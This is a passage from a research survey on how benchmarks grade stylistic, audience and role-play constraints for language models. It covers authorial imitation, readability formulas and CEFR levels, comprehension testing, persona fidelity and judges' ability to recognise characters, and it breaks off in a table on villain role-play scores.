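The 92.2 percent score for news is weak evidence of imitation, since the model scored 87.7 percent without seeing any of the journalist's writing, probably because each journalist covers different subjects. Emails give the clearest evidence, since the samples doubled the score. The samples also helped with blogs and forum posts, but the scores stayed far below those for real texts.

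The verification model accepted 65.9 percent of Gemini's forum posts but only 21.3 percent of its blog posts, whereas the attribution model had found the blog posts more convincing. Content is also a problem for verification, because the model compared each imitation with the same text that the summary came from. GPTZero was the strictest test. It classified at most 54 percent of any model's texts as human, and less than 1 percent of GPT-4o's blog and forum posts, though Wang and colleagues suspect it may be tuned to detect OpenAI's models.

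Giving the model ten samples instead of two made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made results worse. For emails, it cut the attribution score from 69.3 to 36.0 percent on average across three models, perhaps because texts on one topic show less of a person's range. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The study had no large group of human readers, so it can't show whether the writers' friends would have noticed the difference.

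### Who judges a literary imitation?

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) used human readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. Writers trained in leading American creative-writing programmes and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The models first worked from instructions and examples in a prompt. For 30 of the authors, the researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which.

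The paper reports odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the choices behind them. The expert readers' odds ratio of 8.16 for style after fine-tuning means that they chose the AI passage about 74 percent of the time. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds: (0.74/0.26)² is about 8.1. Converting the other ratios in the same way gives these approximate shares of comparisons won by AI:

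| Readers and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

With prompting alone, a benchmark's result depends on who grades it. Experts would have rated the imitations poor, while general readers would have rated them as good as the human ones. Experts also agreed with one another far more about style (a kappa of 0.58, compared with 0.10 among general readers). A single general reader's judgment is therefore close to useless as a reference label, although the average of several hundred can still show a preference.

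The two groups seem to have looked for different things. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed the reasons given by the same 28 writers and by 131 lay readers. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional effect. The writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax, and how these served the passage. The lay standard may be right for a user who wants a birthday poem in the manner of a favourite poet, but it is wrong for a publisher who wants a convincing continuation of a dead author's novel.

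Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing the marks of AI writing. An AI detector flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Expert readers were less likely to choose passages with higher detection scores, and features such as the density of clichés explained 16 percent of that link before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards. The AI passages were compared with other people's imitations of Han Kang, so the results don't show that readers would mistake the AI passages for her own writing.

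*The human-authorship halo* (2025) tested people and AI judges on versions of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in 99 ways. Both were swayed by what they were told about who wrote a passage. A judge that knows which text came from a model may therefore grade it on its source as well as its style.

### The default voice

Some of a model's usual writing style persists even when users ask for a different one. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories from sources such as Reddit posts and oral histories. One prompt asked the model to improve the story and keep its meaning, another to rewrite it, and a third to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone". He then measured 13 features of style, such as word length and the frequency of contractions.

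When simply asked to improve the stories, all three models moved all 13 features in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31 percent and commas rose by 67 percent. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 percent. GPT-5.4 changed "We'd been friends since year 9" to "We had been friends since Year 9". Asking the models to rewrite the stories had almost the same effect, so the word "improve" wasn't the cause.

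Asking models to keep the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third. Van Nuenen measures each change with Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, where 0.8 is conventionally large. The average d across features and models fell from 1.11 to 0.76.

| Model | "Improve" | "Improve" and preserve the voice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 0.93 |
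| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 0.97 |

The instruction affected some features much more than others. GPT-5.4 and Claude stopped removing contractions and even added a few. But a measure of vocabulary variety still rose by 35 percent, and first-person pronouns declined almost as much as before. The models also kept dropping words like "because" and adding phrases of hindsight like "looking back". They seem to have preserved the most conspicuous sign of an informal voice while still changing the less visible ones.

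These features don't measure whether a reader would have missed the original voice. "Improve this, but keep my voice" also asks for two things that can conflict, and a human editor would probably remove some repetition too. Still, the changes made the stories more alike. When van Nuenen used style to match each rewrite from the plain request to the nearest of the 300 originals, he found the right one 14.3 percent of the time for GPT-5.4, 1.7 percent for Claude and 1.0 percent for Gemini, compared with 0.3 percent by chance.

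Developers' published guidance puts the user's choice of style first. OpenAI (2025), in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, classes some defaults as guidelines that a request can override without mentioning them. If a user asks for a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing no longer applies. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, explain that the Spec also covers default personality and style, and present tests of how well models follow it. Anthropic's *Tailor Claude’s responses to your personal style* describes presets such as "Formal" and "Concise", as well as an option for users to create a style from samples of their own writing, which is close to what Wang and colleagues tested. By these standards, a model that keeps its default voice when a user clearly asks for another has failed to follow the instruction.

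### Asking for mistakes

An ordinary person's style includes habits that an editor would correct. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* reports that, on inspection, models' imitations often lacked trailing dots, odd capitalization and niche slang. A model trained on polished answers has had little practice at producing these features deliberately.

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests requests that run against trained habits. It has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. Two types concern style and form. "Intentional textual flaws" asks for errors, for example an answer in three sentences with one typo in the first, two in the second and three in the third. "Counter-conventional formatting" asks for something like ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs. These are the scores on the English questions:

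| Model | Deliberate flaws | Unusual formatting |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (high effort) | 88.4 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 83.7 | 72.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 83.7 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 56.6 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.0 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-235B (no thinking) | 35.7 | 21.7 |

*Inverse IFEval* has only 43 English questions on flaws and 41 on formatting, so small differences mean little. All these models are also from 2025. The gap between the two versions of Qwen3-235B is large enough to matter. The version without thinking ranked 5th of 15 models on IFEval, whose rules mostly fit normal good writing, but 15th on *Inverse IFEval*. Reasoning before answering may let a model notice that the request differs from what it usually writes.

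The first judge also had trouble with these requests, agreeing with human experts 88 percent of the time. The researchers raised agreement to 98 percent by choosing the most accurate judge and prompt layout for each type of question and adding explanations and examples of correct grading. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because they picked the judges and prompts by their accuracy. But the improvement suggests that a general-purpose judge may share the models' tendencies and could mark a requested typo as a fault.

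## Audience constraints: writing for a particular reader

An audience constraint requires a text to have a certain effect on a certain kind of reader, for example that a ten-year-old can understand it. A stylistic constraint, such as "use simple language", concerns only the text. The same short text about the moon could satisfy that stylistic constraint for both children and adults who are learning English, but the two groups need different texts because the adults probably know what an orbit is and lack only the English word.

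Benchmarks often treat the two types as one. *WILDIFEVAL* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of about 7,500 real requests, gives the example of a 100-word summary of computer science for high-school students. It classifies "suitable for high school students" under style and tone, and a judge reads the summary and answers yes without any student having read it. CFBench's relatively high scores for audience constraints also come from a judge.

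A request to write "for a ten-year-old" can require at least six things of a card about the moon:

| Requirement | A sentence that fails it |
|---|---|
| Familiar words | The lunar disc waxes and wanes. |
| Simple sentences | The moon, which the sun lights from one side, seems, as it goes round the earth, to change shape. |
| No missing background | It works just like the phases of Venus. |
| Examples the reader knows | The bright part shrinks a little each night, like the balance on a mortgage. |
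| Leaving out what the reader doesn't need | The cycle takes 29.53059 days. |
| Respect | You're too little to understand why, so just enjoy the pretty moon! |

A program can roughly check the first two by counting, but the others depend on facts about the reader. For example, a class that has just studied Venus would have no trouble with the third sentence.

### The Flesch-Kincaid grade

Rudolf Flesch published a formula for reading ease in 1948, and in 1975 J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues adapted it for the US Navy so that the result is an American school grade:

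grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The first fraction is the average sentence length and the second is the average number of syllables per word. A result of 5 means that the text should suit a fifth-grader, who is ten or eleven. Here are two passages about the moon:

- Passage A: "The moon has no light of its own. The sun shines on it. As the moon goes around us, we see more or less of the bright side."
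- Passage B: "The phases of the moon result from changes in the visible portion of its illuminated hemisphere during each orbit of the earth."

Passage A has 28 words, 3 sentences and 29 syllables, so its grade is 3.64 + 12.22 − 15.59, or about 0.3. Passage B has 22 words, 1 sentence and 36 syllables, which gives 8.58 + 19.31 − 15.59, or 12.3. The formula puts A before the first grade and B in the last year of high school, which seems roughly right.

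The formula doesn't measure whether a reader knows what the words mean. Take this passage: "The Fed cut rates. Bonds rose on the news. Those who were short had to buy back at a loss." It has 20 words, 3 sentences and 20 syllables, so its grade is 2.60 + 11.80 − 15.59, or −1.2, which rates it easier than passage A. A ten-year-old could read almost every word aloud without knowing that the Fed is America's central bank, or that people who are "short" have sold borrowed bonds in the hope that the price will fall. The formula doesn't account for word order either, so passage A would keep its grade if someone reversed the words in every sentence.

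Readability formulas can also overestimate how hard a text is to read. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) describes a summary about "acute respiratory distress syndrome". The summary explains the term as "a very serious lung disease". People gave it 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, but most formulas put it at college level or higher. The formulas count the long medical term as difficult but don't account for the explanation next to it.

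### Language-proficiency levels

The Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR) describes six levels of ability in a foreign language, from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most advanced, mostly in terms of what learners can do. An A1 learner, for example, can use familiar everyday expressions and hold a simple conversation if the other person speaks slowly and clearly.

These levels measure language proficiency, not age. A surgeon who has just moved to Spain may read Spanish at A1, so she needs easy words but no explanation of what a kidney does. A ten-year-old in Madrid can read harder Spanish but needs that explanation.

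The CEFR level descriptions don't specify which words or sentences belong to a level, so researchers have to add their own measure. They can look up every word in a vocabulary list sorted by level, or train a classifier on texts that experts have labelled. *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models* (2026) derives rules from six features of a text, including its Flesch-Kincaid grade. Using that grade brings back some of the formula's faults, and *DETECT* (2025) warns that Flesch scores can't reliably predict CEFR levels, especially outside English.

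### Do models reach the level?

Models usually adjust a text toward the intended reader, but often not far enough. In *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 answered "why" questions for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. For 400 of the questions, three people read each explanation without knowing its target and chose the level it seemed to suit. The majority chose the intended level about half the time, compared with the third expected from guessing. They judged most of the explanations to be at high-school level. The average sentence was only slightly longer for graduate readers (20.0 words) than for elementary readers (18.4 words).

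Explanations the researchers found on the web matched their intended level 79 percent of the time. That comparison covers only 40 questions and favours the web explanations, because two researchers chose each one for its fit and took the elementary ones from a forum devoted to simple explanations. The GPT-4 version also dates from 2023.

Newer models still do poorly at the lowest levels. Jeong, Park and Yu (2026), in *Right at My Level*, asked several models to rewrite Wikipedia articles so that every word except names was at or below a given level, then measured the share of content words that met this target. At A1 in English, the share was 20.2 percent in the original articles, 42.6 percent on average in the models' rewrites and 45.1 percent in GPT-5.2's. At the easiest Korean level, the models raised the share only from 19.5 to 29.8 percent.

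The task partly explains these poor results. The prompt forbade the models to shorten or omit anything, and it may be impossible to put everything in an encyclopedia article into beginner's English. Jeong and colleagues also turned reasoning off and counted any word missing from their lists as too hard. A writer who could leave things out would do better on vocabulary but lose some of the original's meaning. In *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 45 of 60 simplified texts matched their target level, but similarity in meaning to the originals fell as the target level got lower, especially for scientific texts.

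It is also hard to get a model to write at a particular grade level by prompting alone. *Classroom AI* (Oh, Whang and colleagues, 2026) reports on six versions of GPT-4o-mini, each trained for a different range of grades from lower elementary to adult. The trained models' answers fell in the intended range 35.64 percentage points more often than answers from prompting alone. But the researchers used the same seven readability formulas to sort the training examples and to grade the answers, so the models were trained on the measure used to test them.

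Oh and colleagues also asked 108 adults to rank six answers to the same question by difficulty. Their rankings matched the intended order well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match. This shows that the answer written for first-graders was easier than the one written for third-graders, but not that a first-grader could follow it. One participant gave the lowest mark to a clear explanation of part of a computer network because young children would "struggle with the concept itself".

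Some requests name a readability score. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* includes a target of 70 to 80 on Flesch's reading-ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text. Seven models met this target between 42 and 81 percent of the time, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 percent. All seven met the requested tone at least 99 percent of the time, but a judge graded tone while a program graded readability, so some of the gap may come from a lenient judge. For nearly all the models, the readability target also conflicted with required keywords, which are often long.

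The difficulty of a model's language can also drift during a conversation. In *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025) had four small models act as Spanish tutors for learners at A1, B1 or C1, with the same model playing the student. The tutors' messages differed in difficulty across the three levels at first, but the differences shrank over nine turns.

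#### Perfect scores from a classifier

Systems that write many versions of a text and pick one get the best results on CEFR levels. *Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 20 teams rewrote 100 English texts at A2 and B1. A classifier estimated the level of each rewrite. The organisers measured the error in levels, so 0 means every text was on target and 1 could mean every text was one level off.

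Two teams had an error of exactly 0 when the organisers' classifier graded their texts. One of them had used the same classifier to choose among its candidates, and the winner had generated up to 120 candidates per text. The organisers also ran the classifier on simplifications by English teachers, whose error averaged 0.6. More than a dozen of the 48 submissions had a lower error.

The classifier probably applies a somewhat different standard for B1 than the teachers do, and the winning systems matched the classifier's. A less likely explanation is that the teachers often missed the level and the systems didn't. Classifiers like this one are rarely far off. *Classifying German Language Proficiency Levels Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports one that placed every text within one level of the right answer. But an error of one level is enough to confuse A2 with B1, the two targets in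 the competition. The organisers had no money for experts to read the submissions.

### Formulas, judges and readers

Cachola and colleagues compared eight formulas and five model judges with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. These are some of the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| Grader | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid | 0.16 |
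| Dale-Chall, which uses a list of familiar words | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.56 |

Flesch-Kincaid was the most popular measure in the 18 papers that Cachola and colleagues surveyed, but it is one of the weakest in this comparison. Every language-model judge did better than every formula, although the judges' figures come from the best of three prompts, which told the judge to assume an adult reader and not to use readability formulas. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) also ranks judges above formulas across five datasets, with correlations of up to 0.73 for the judges.

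A judge may do better because it can detect whether the text explains a term. But all these comparisons use people's opinions of how readable a text is, and readers can be wrong about what they have understood.

In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 adults with no medical training each read six summaries of medical research, answered questions about them and rated them on nine qualities, including simplicity and how well the summary matched their knowledge. The ratings had almost no correlation with scores on the questions (0.08 at most). With 50 people, a weak link could have gone undetected, but a strong one would probably have shown up. *ReLay* also cites an earlier study in which readers rated summaries by models and by people about equally but understood the human ones better.

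The intended reader also might not notice when a simplified text has lost precision, though an expert would. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from other scientific fields preferred a model's simplified summary for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. The model had made some of the summaries easier by replacing terms such as "NP-hard" with vaguer phrases.

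### What would a correct grade be?

A benchmark could decide whether a ten-year-old would understand a passage by using a judge's guess, a teacher's opinion or a comprehension test given to ten-year-olds.

Testing a text on its intended readers is the best-justified way to grade an audience constraint, because it measures the effect the user asked for. Audience constraints are unusual among soft constraints in having such a test to settle disagreements. If two people disagree about whether ten-year-olds can follow a card, they can check with a class of ten-year-olds, but they may have no similar way to settle whether the card sounds cheerful.

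Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, show how much work a good test of comprehension takes. They tested whether people understand difficult texts better after Google's Gemini has simplified them. They chose 31 texts on subjects such as law, finance and medicine and wrote two multiple-choice questions for each without seeing the simplified versions. After three pilot studies, they randomly assigned 4,563 adults to read the original, the simplified text or both. They excluded people who had studied the subject and might already know the answers.

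Readers who could look back at the text answered 44.3 percent of questions correctly with the original and 48.2 percent with the simplified version. For medical papers, the gain was 14.6 points. The questions had five options, so guessing would score 20 percent. Even with the simplified version, readers got more than half the answers wrong, which a readability score would not have shown.

No benchmark could test every response on real children. If 70 percent of ten-year-olds can answer a question about a text, a sample of 30 will estimate that share to within about 16 percentage points. At 30 children per response, a benchmark with 500 responses would need 15,000 readings to grade one model, plus parents' consent and a new set of questions for each text. A language-model judge could grade all 500 in minutes.

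A comprehension test has its own weaknesses. Children may already know why the moon changes shape, so the researchers would need a second group to answer without reading the card. Someone also has to decide how many children must understand the card. A good score wouldn't show that the card is interesting or polite.

The cost of hiring teachers as judges falls between that of using ordinary raters and that of testing on children. Unlike most raters, teachers have seen children misread things that adults find obvious. ELI-Why asked members of the public to think like educators when they judged the level of its explanations. But even a teacher's opinion is a prediction, and checking its accuracy would require a test on children.

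The sensible compromise is to test children on a few dozen texts, see whether teachers or judges predict the results better, and use the better predictor for the remaining texts, reporting its error. *Can LLMs Control Readability?* (2026) combines measures of vocabulary, syntax and overall difficulty for Arabic. This is better than relying on one formula, but it still doesn't measure how well readers understand the text. The studies by Guidroz, Chan, Joshi, Oh and their colleagues tested only adults, so their results can't validate a score for "suitable for a ten-year-old". For now, that score rests on guesses by adults or models.

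### Stereotypes and condescension

A user who asks for a text "for a retired farmer" tells the model almost nothing about what the farmer knows. The model has to rely on what it has learned about retired farmers in general, some of which will be stereotype. This suggests that a model that follows audience constraints better will also treat people more as typical members of a group.

Joshi and colleagues noticed that when GPT-4 wrote for readers with an elementary education, it often mentioned "playing in the park" or "other kids", as if the readers were children. The study was about adults, including people who had left school early. The phrase "elementary school" may have caused the mistake, and the researchers told the model to leave out such references. They didn't measure whether the adults would have felt patronized.

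Chan and colleagues measured bias directly. They gave five models profiles of their participants, including details such as income, ethnicity, health knowledge and trust in different sources. A judge then looked for summaries that introduced or strengthened a biased view of a protected group. It found no such summaries when the models had no profile. When the profile was a first-person life story, the rate was 6.5 percent for Qwen3-4B, 1.0 percent for Mistral 7B and 0.7 percent for MedGemma 27B. The rate was zero for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 in every condition, but GPT-5.2 was also the judge, which makes its own rate of zero less convincing. The measure also wouldn't catch a summary that was merely condescending.

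One reply is that a model always writes for some reader, even when the request names none. When Joshi and colleagues named no audience, GPT-4's explanations closely resembled the ones it wrote for high-school readers. If requests never named an audience, everyone would get text written for that level, including the physics graduates in the study. GPT-4 gave these graduates a suitably advanced explanation that taught them something on only 19 percent of questions.

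It is better to describe what readers know and want than who they are. Chan and colleagues had participants ask a chatbot at least three questions, and the chatbot then wrote a summary based on the conversation. Participants understood these summaries better than summaries by experts (an average score of 9.83 versus 9.03) and found them better tailored. The conversation itself may have helped as much as the tailoring, and the expert summaries were always shown first. But the researchers found no reliable link between 18 facts about participants' backgrounds and how well they understood or liked the summaries, though with 50 participants they could have missed a modest one.

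Profiles can still help. With a structured profile, GPT-5.2 supplied 55 percent of the definitions, examples and other help that readers had asked for, compared with 33 percent without one. The profiles included what people already knew about each topic as well as their income and ethnicity, and Chan and colleagues didn't separate the two kinds of information. A model summarizing kidney disease can take into account that a reader has never heard of nephritis without using her income.

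Users often identify the reader only by group, as in "explain video calls to my grandmother". The model can explain each step for someone who has never made a video call, without assuming that she is afraid of computers. A grader would need to check separately whether she could follow the steps and whether she would feel talked down to. People her age are better placed than a judge to answer the second question.

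## Role constraints: answering as someone else

A role constraint requires a model to answer as someone else, such as a tax adviser, Confucius or a person the user has made up. Unlike a constraint on authorial style, it also covers what that person knows and believes. Zhang and colleagues put all these requests into one CFBench subcategory, defined by a character's traits, language and behaviour. That definition suits Confucius better than the tax adviser, whose character probably doesn't matter to the user.

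The three kinds of role have different standards of success. In this table, the invented persona is "Mara, 62, a retired ferry captain who distrusts banks".

| | Tax adviser | Confucius | Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Clear and professional | Like his recorded sayings | Plausible for a retired captain |
| Knowledge | Current tax law | What someone in China could know around 500 BC | What her life could have taught her |
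| Values | The client's interests, within the law | Duty to parents, respect for ritual | Distrust of banks |
| Decisions | What a competent adviser would recommend | What follows from his teaching | What fits the description |
| Over many turns | Remembers the client's circumstances | Doesn't slip into modern speech | Doesn't contradict what she has already said |

Users assign an occupational role mostly to get a good answer, so a model playing a tax adviser fails if it sounds professional but quotes the wrong rate. When the role is a known character, a grader can compare the response with an outside record. An invented character has no such record. If the prompt describes Mara in only one line, a grader can't say that she wouldn't like opera. But the model must stay consistent with the details it adds. If it gives Mara a daughter in Bergen and calls her childless eight messages later,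 it has made a mistake that a judge can't catch by reading only the latest message.

### A checklist for Confucius

CFBench's example, "You are Confucius, how do you decide?", leaves out what there is to decide. Suppose the user adds: "I have a job offer abroad, but my father is old and wants me to stay. Could I leave him a chatbot for company?" A checklist might have five questions:

1. Does the response speak as Confucius throughout?
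2. Does it sound like his recorded sayings?
3. Does its reasoning rest on values he taught?
4. Does it reach a decision?
5. Does it treat the chatbot as something he has never heard of?

A response that opens with "As an AI, I can't speak for Confucius" fails the first question. The main record for answering the second is the *Analects*, a collection of his sayings and short exchanges with his disciples. A judge could wrongly accept a string of generic proverbs, which match the popular idea of Confucius better than the book.

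In the *Analects*, Confucius advises children not to travel far while their parents are alive, or at least to have a definite destination. He could tell the user to stay, or to go and make sure the father always knows where to find his child, so the checklist shouldn't name one right decision. It also shouldn't require the same advice for every user, because Confucius fits his advice to the person. When two disciples ask whether to act at once on what they have learned, he tells the rash one to wait and the timid one to go ahead.

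The fifth question is the hardest to write because the request doesn't specify which Confucius the user wants. An explanation of how chatbots work would be accurate but out of role. A Confucius in role might ask what a chatbot is, then repeat his complaint about people who think it is enough to feed their parents, when they feed their dogs and horses too. But some users want a Confucius who knows about current events, and would find it tiresome to explain a chatbot to him. For them, question 5 tests the wrong thing.

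### Fidelity against helpfulness

A trainee teacher might ask a model to play a pupil who believes that summer comes when the earth is closest to the sun. If the trainee then asks the pupil why July is warm, a correct answer ruins the exercise, though it would be right from a model playing an astronomer. A judge asked only "Is this a good answer?" has to guess whether the user wanted fidelity to the role or a helpful answer. The checklist can settle this by making the mistaken belief a primary constraint for the pupil, and accuracy a primary constraint for the astronomer or the tax adviser.

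*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured one kind of fidelity by giving nine open models roles with six levels of schooling, from "uneducated" to graduate, and testing them on 27 tasks in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The fidelity score is the Kendall's tau between the expected ranking of the roles and their actual ranking by performance. A model therefore gets the highest score only if its "uneducated" persona gets the most questions wrong.

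On average, each step up in schooling raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 3.5 points from the bottom to the top. Among real people, the gap on college-level physics would surely be far larger. A model's accuracy can rise in the right order across all six roles, giving a perfect tau, even if the model barely plays any of them. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites similar findings from earlier work, in which models did well on test questions even when told to simulate struggling students.

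Attempts to protect accuracy can weaken the role further. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also had models answer without a role first and then revise the answer in role. In the largest models, this reduced the influence of irrelevant details such as the persona's name. But fidelity to the role often declined, probably because the models stayed close to their first answers.

### Does an expert role make answers more accurate?

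Many guides to prompting recommend opening with "You are an expert in...". Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that an expert role either raised accuracy or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 percent of the 27 tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Expert roles worked best with Llama-3.1-70B, which improved on 37 percent of tasks when the role named a fairly specific field, such as ancient history, and got significantly worse on none. Gemma-2-27B, given very narrow roles such as an expert in Minoan civilization, got worse on 22 percent of tasks and better on 11 percent.

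Irrelevant details often affected the results. For example, the researchers told a model that its name was Gustavo or Yumi, or that its favourite colour was green. In the worst cases, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. The researchers' measure takes the lowest result among twelve names or six colours, so it partly reflects chance. However, in a separate analysis, names and colours also lowered accuracy on average.

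Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that assigning a role made models less accurate on knowledge questions. They tested six models with twelve roles, each written at three lengths. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, accuracy was 71.6 percent without a role, 68.0 percent with the shortest version of the role and 66.3 percent with the longest.

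They also used MT-Bench, on which a judge scores written answers out of ten. These are some of the changes when the model had a long description of an expert in the right field:

| Kind of question | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Extracting information | +0.65 |
| Science and engineering | +0.60 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 |
| Mathematics | −0.10 |
| Humanities | −0.20 |
| Coding | −0.65 |

MT-Bench has only ten questions of each kind, so a few answers can move these averages. In one case, a model with no assigned role correctly gave the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. When asked to answer as a mathematics expert, it miscounted the outcomes, and its score fell from 9 to 1.5.

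The gains seem to come mostly from the style and structure of the answers. When asked to write an email requesting a supervisor's feedback on a report, the model in the role of a writing expert added a subject line, a polite opening and three numbered points, and its score rose from 7 to 9. Hu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the gains in science and engineering, where the role adds no facts but leads the model to structure its answers as the judge expects. In two models trained on worked examples of reasoning, every expert role improved the scores for reasoning, coding and science, whatever its field. This suggests that the improvement came from the longer prompt rather than the expertise.

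The two studies used different models and questions, which may explain why one found mostly neutral effects on accuracy and the other a loss. Neither gives much reason to expect that telling a model "you are a tax adviser" will make the figures in its answer more accurate. The role may well make the answer read like an adviser's letter, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that this could lead users to trust it too much.

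### Can judges tell who is speaking?

Researchers usually use a language model to judge role-play, which assumes that the model can recognize a character. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a basic form of that skill. The judge gets two lines of dialogue, the name of the first speaker, and profiles of four candidates, and has to pick which candidate spoke the second line. Most of the dialogue comes from 771 English novels, and some from Chinese screenplays. A smaller part of the test uses videos in which experts explain a subject to people at five levels, from a child to a fellow expert, and the judge has to identify the level.

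The researchers deliberately made the test hard. For the novels and screenplays, they chose wrong candidates whose profiles resembled the right one. They also dropped very short lines and every case where the model Qwen-max's confidence in the right answer was above 50 percent. That left 28,565 of more than 110,000 cases.

Most models were right 40 to 60 percent of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 68.8 percent. Twenty students, who each answered 50 questions, averaged 90.8 percent. Their questions were ones DeepSeek-R1 had got wrong with high confidence, so their high average did not come from questions that were easy for models. But because of this filtering, judges would do better on ordinary dialogue than these scores suggest. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

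In one example, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand how important something is, then talks about his suspicions. The other speaker replies that Harry is "getting a bit obsessed with Malfoy". A newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 75 percent probability that this speaker was Hermione and only 10 percent that it was Ron, the actual speaker, because the measured tone didn't fit his usual temper. If the model had been grading role-play, it would presumably have marked down one of Ron's own lines as out of character.

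The answer is slightly ambiguous, since Harry could be complaining about Ron to Hermione. Zhou and colleagues consider it unambiguous because Harry is thinking about Ron. Either way, the people in the study were right so often that ambiguity can explain only a small part of the models' errors.

Two ByteDance models with extra role-play training were worse judges than the models they were based on. Models trained to reason before answering did better, which makes sense if the task depends on what a speaker wants as well as how the speaker talks.

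### Grading sentence by sentence

A single score for a whole response can hide lapses that cancel out. In *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) describe two essays that GPT-4o wrote as someone "neither extrovert nor introvert". The first recounts an ordinary day with a few conversations and an evening of reading. In the second, the writer loves a brainstorming session, suddenly wants to be alone, goes out with friends and regrets it. Both essays score as neutral on average, although the second swings between extroversion and introversion.

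To distinguish them, the researchers had GPT-4o rate each sentence from 1 (very introverted) to 5 (very extroverted). One measure is the share of sentences that fall in the intended range, which for a neutral persona is the middle third of the scale. Another is consistency within the response. On this scale it is

consistency = 1 − (standard deviation of the sentence scores) / 2

Four sentences that score 3, 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as four that score 5, 1, 5 and 1, but the first set gets 1 on both measures and the second gets 0. A third measure compares the spread of scores when the model answers the same prompt several times.

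The study covered fifteen invented personas, one for each of the high, low and neutral levels of five personality traits. Six people compared 250 pairs of sentences, and their rankings matched GPT-4o's fairly well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.67 to 0.76 depending on the trait. The table gives the percentage of sentences that fell in the intended range when GPT-4o also played the personas.

| Persona | Interview | Essay | Social media post |
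|---|---|---|---|
| High, such as "agreeable" | 98 | 93 | 95 |
| Low, such as "disagreeable" | 82 | 60 | 43 |
| Neutral | 40 | 22 | 19 |

The low scores for neutral personas partly reflect a questionable standard that counts a mixture of moods as a failure. Someone who is neither an introvert nor an extrovert may well enjoy a party on Friday and avoid everyone on Saturday, so an essay that shows both moods could be more lifelike than one that shows only one.

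That objection applies less to the low personas, whose results seem to depend on how socially desirable the trait is. In essays, 87 percent of the introvert's sentences were in range, but only 31 percent of the careless person's and 26 percent of the close-minded person's. Shin and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences has pushed models towards traits that people like.

### Villains and egoists

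Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested the same idea on fictional characters. They selected 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and asked models to continue a scene in character. A judge listed each inconsistency and gave it a severity from 1 to 5. If D is the sum of these deductions, Dₘ the largest of them and T the number of turns the character speaks, the score is

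S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

A character who speaks eight times and has two lapses, of severity 3 and 1, scores 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 1.2 = 3.9. The added 1.2 compensates for the greater chance of a mistake in a longer dialogue.

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
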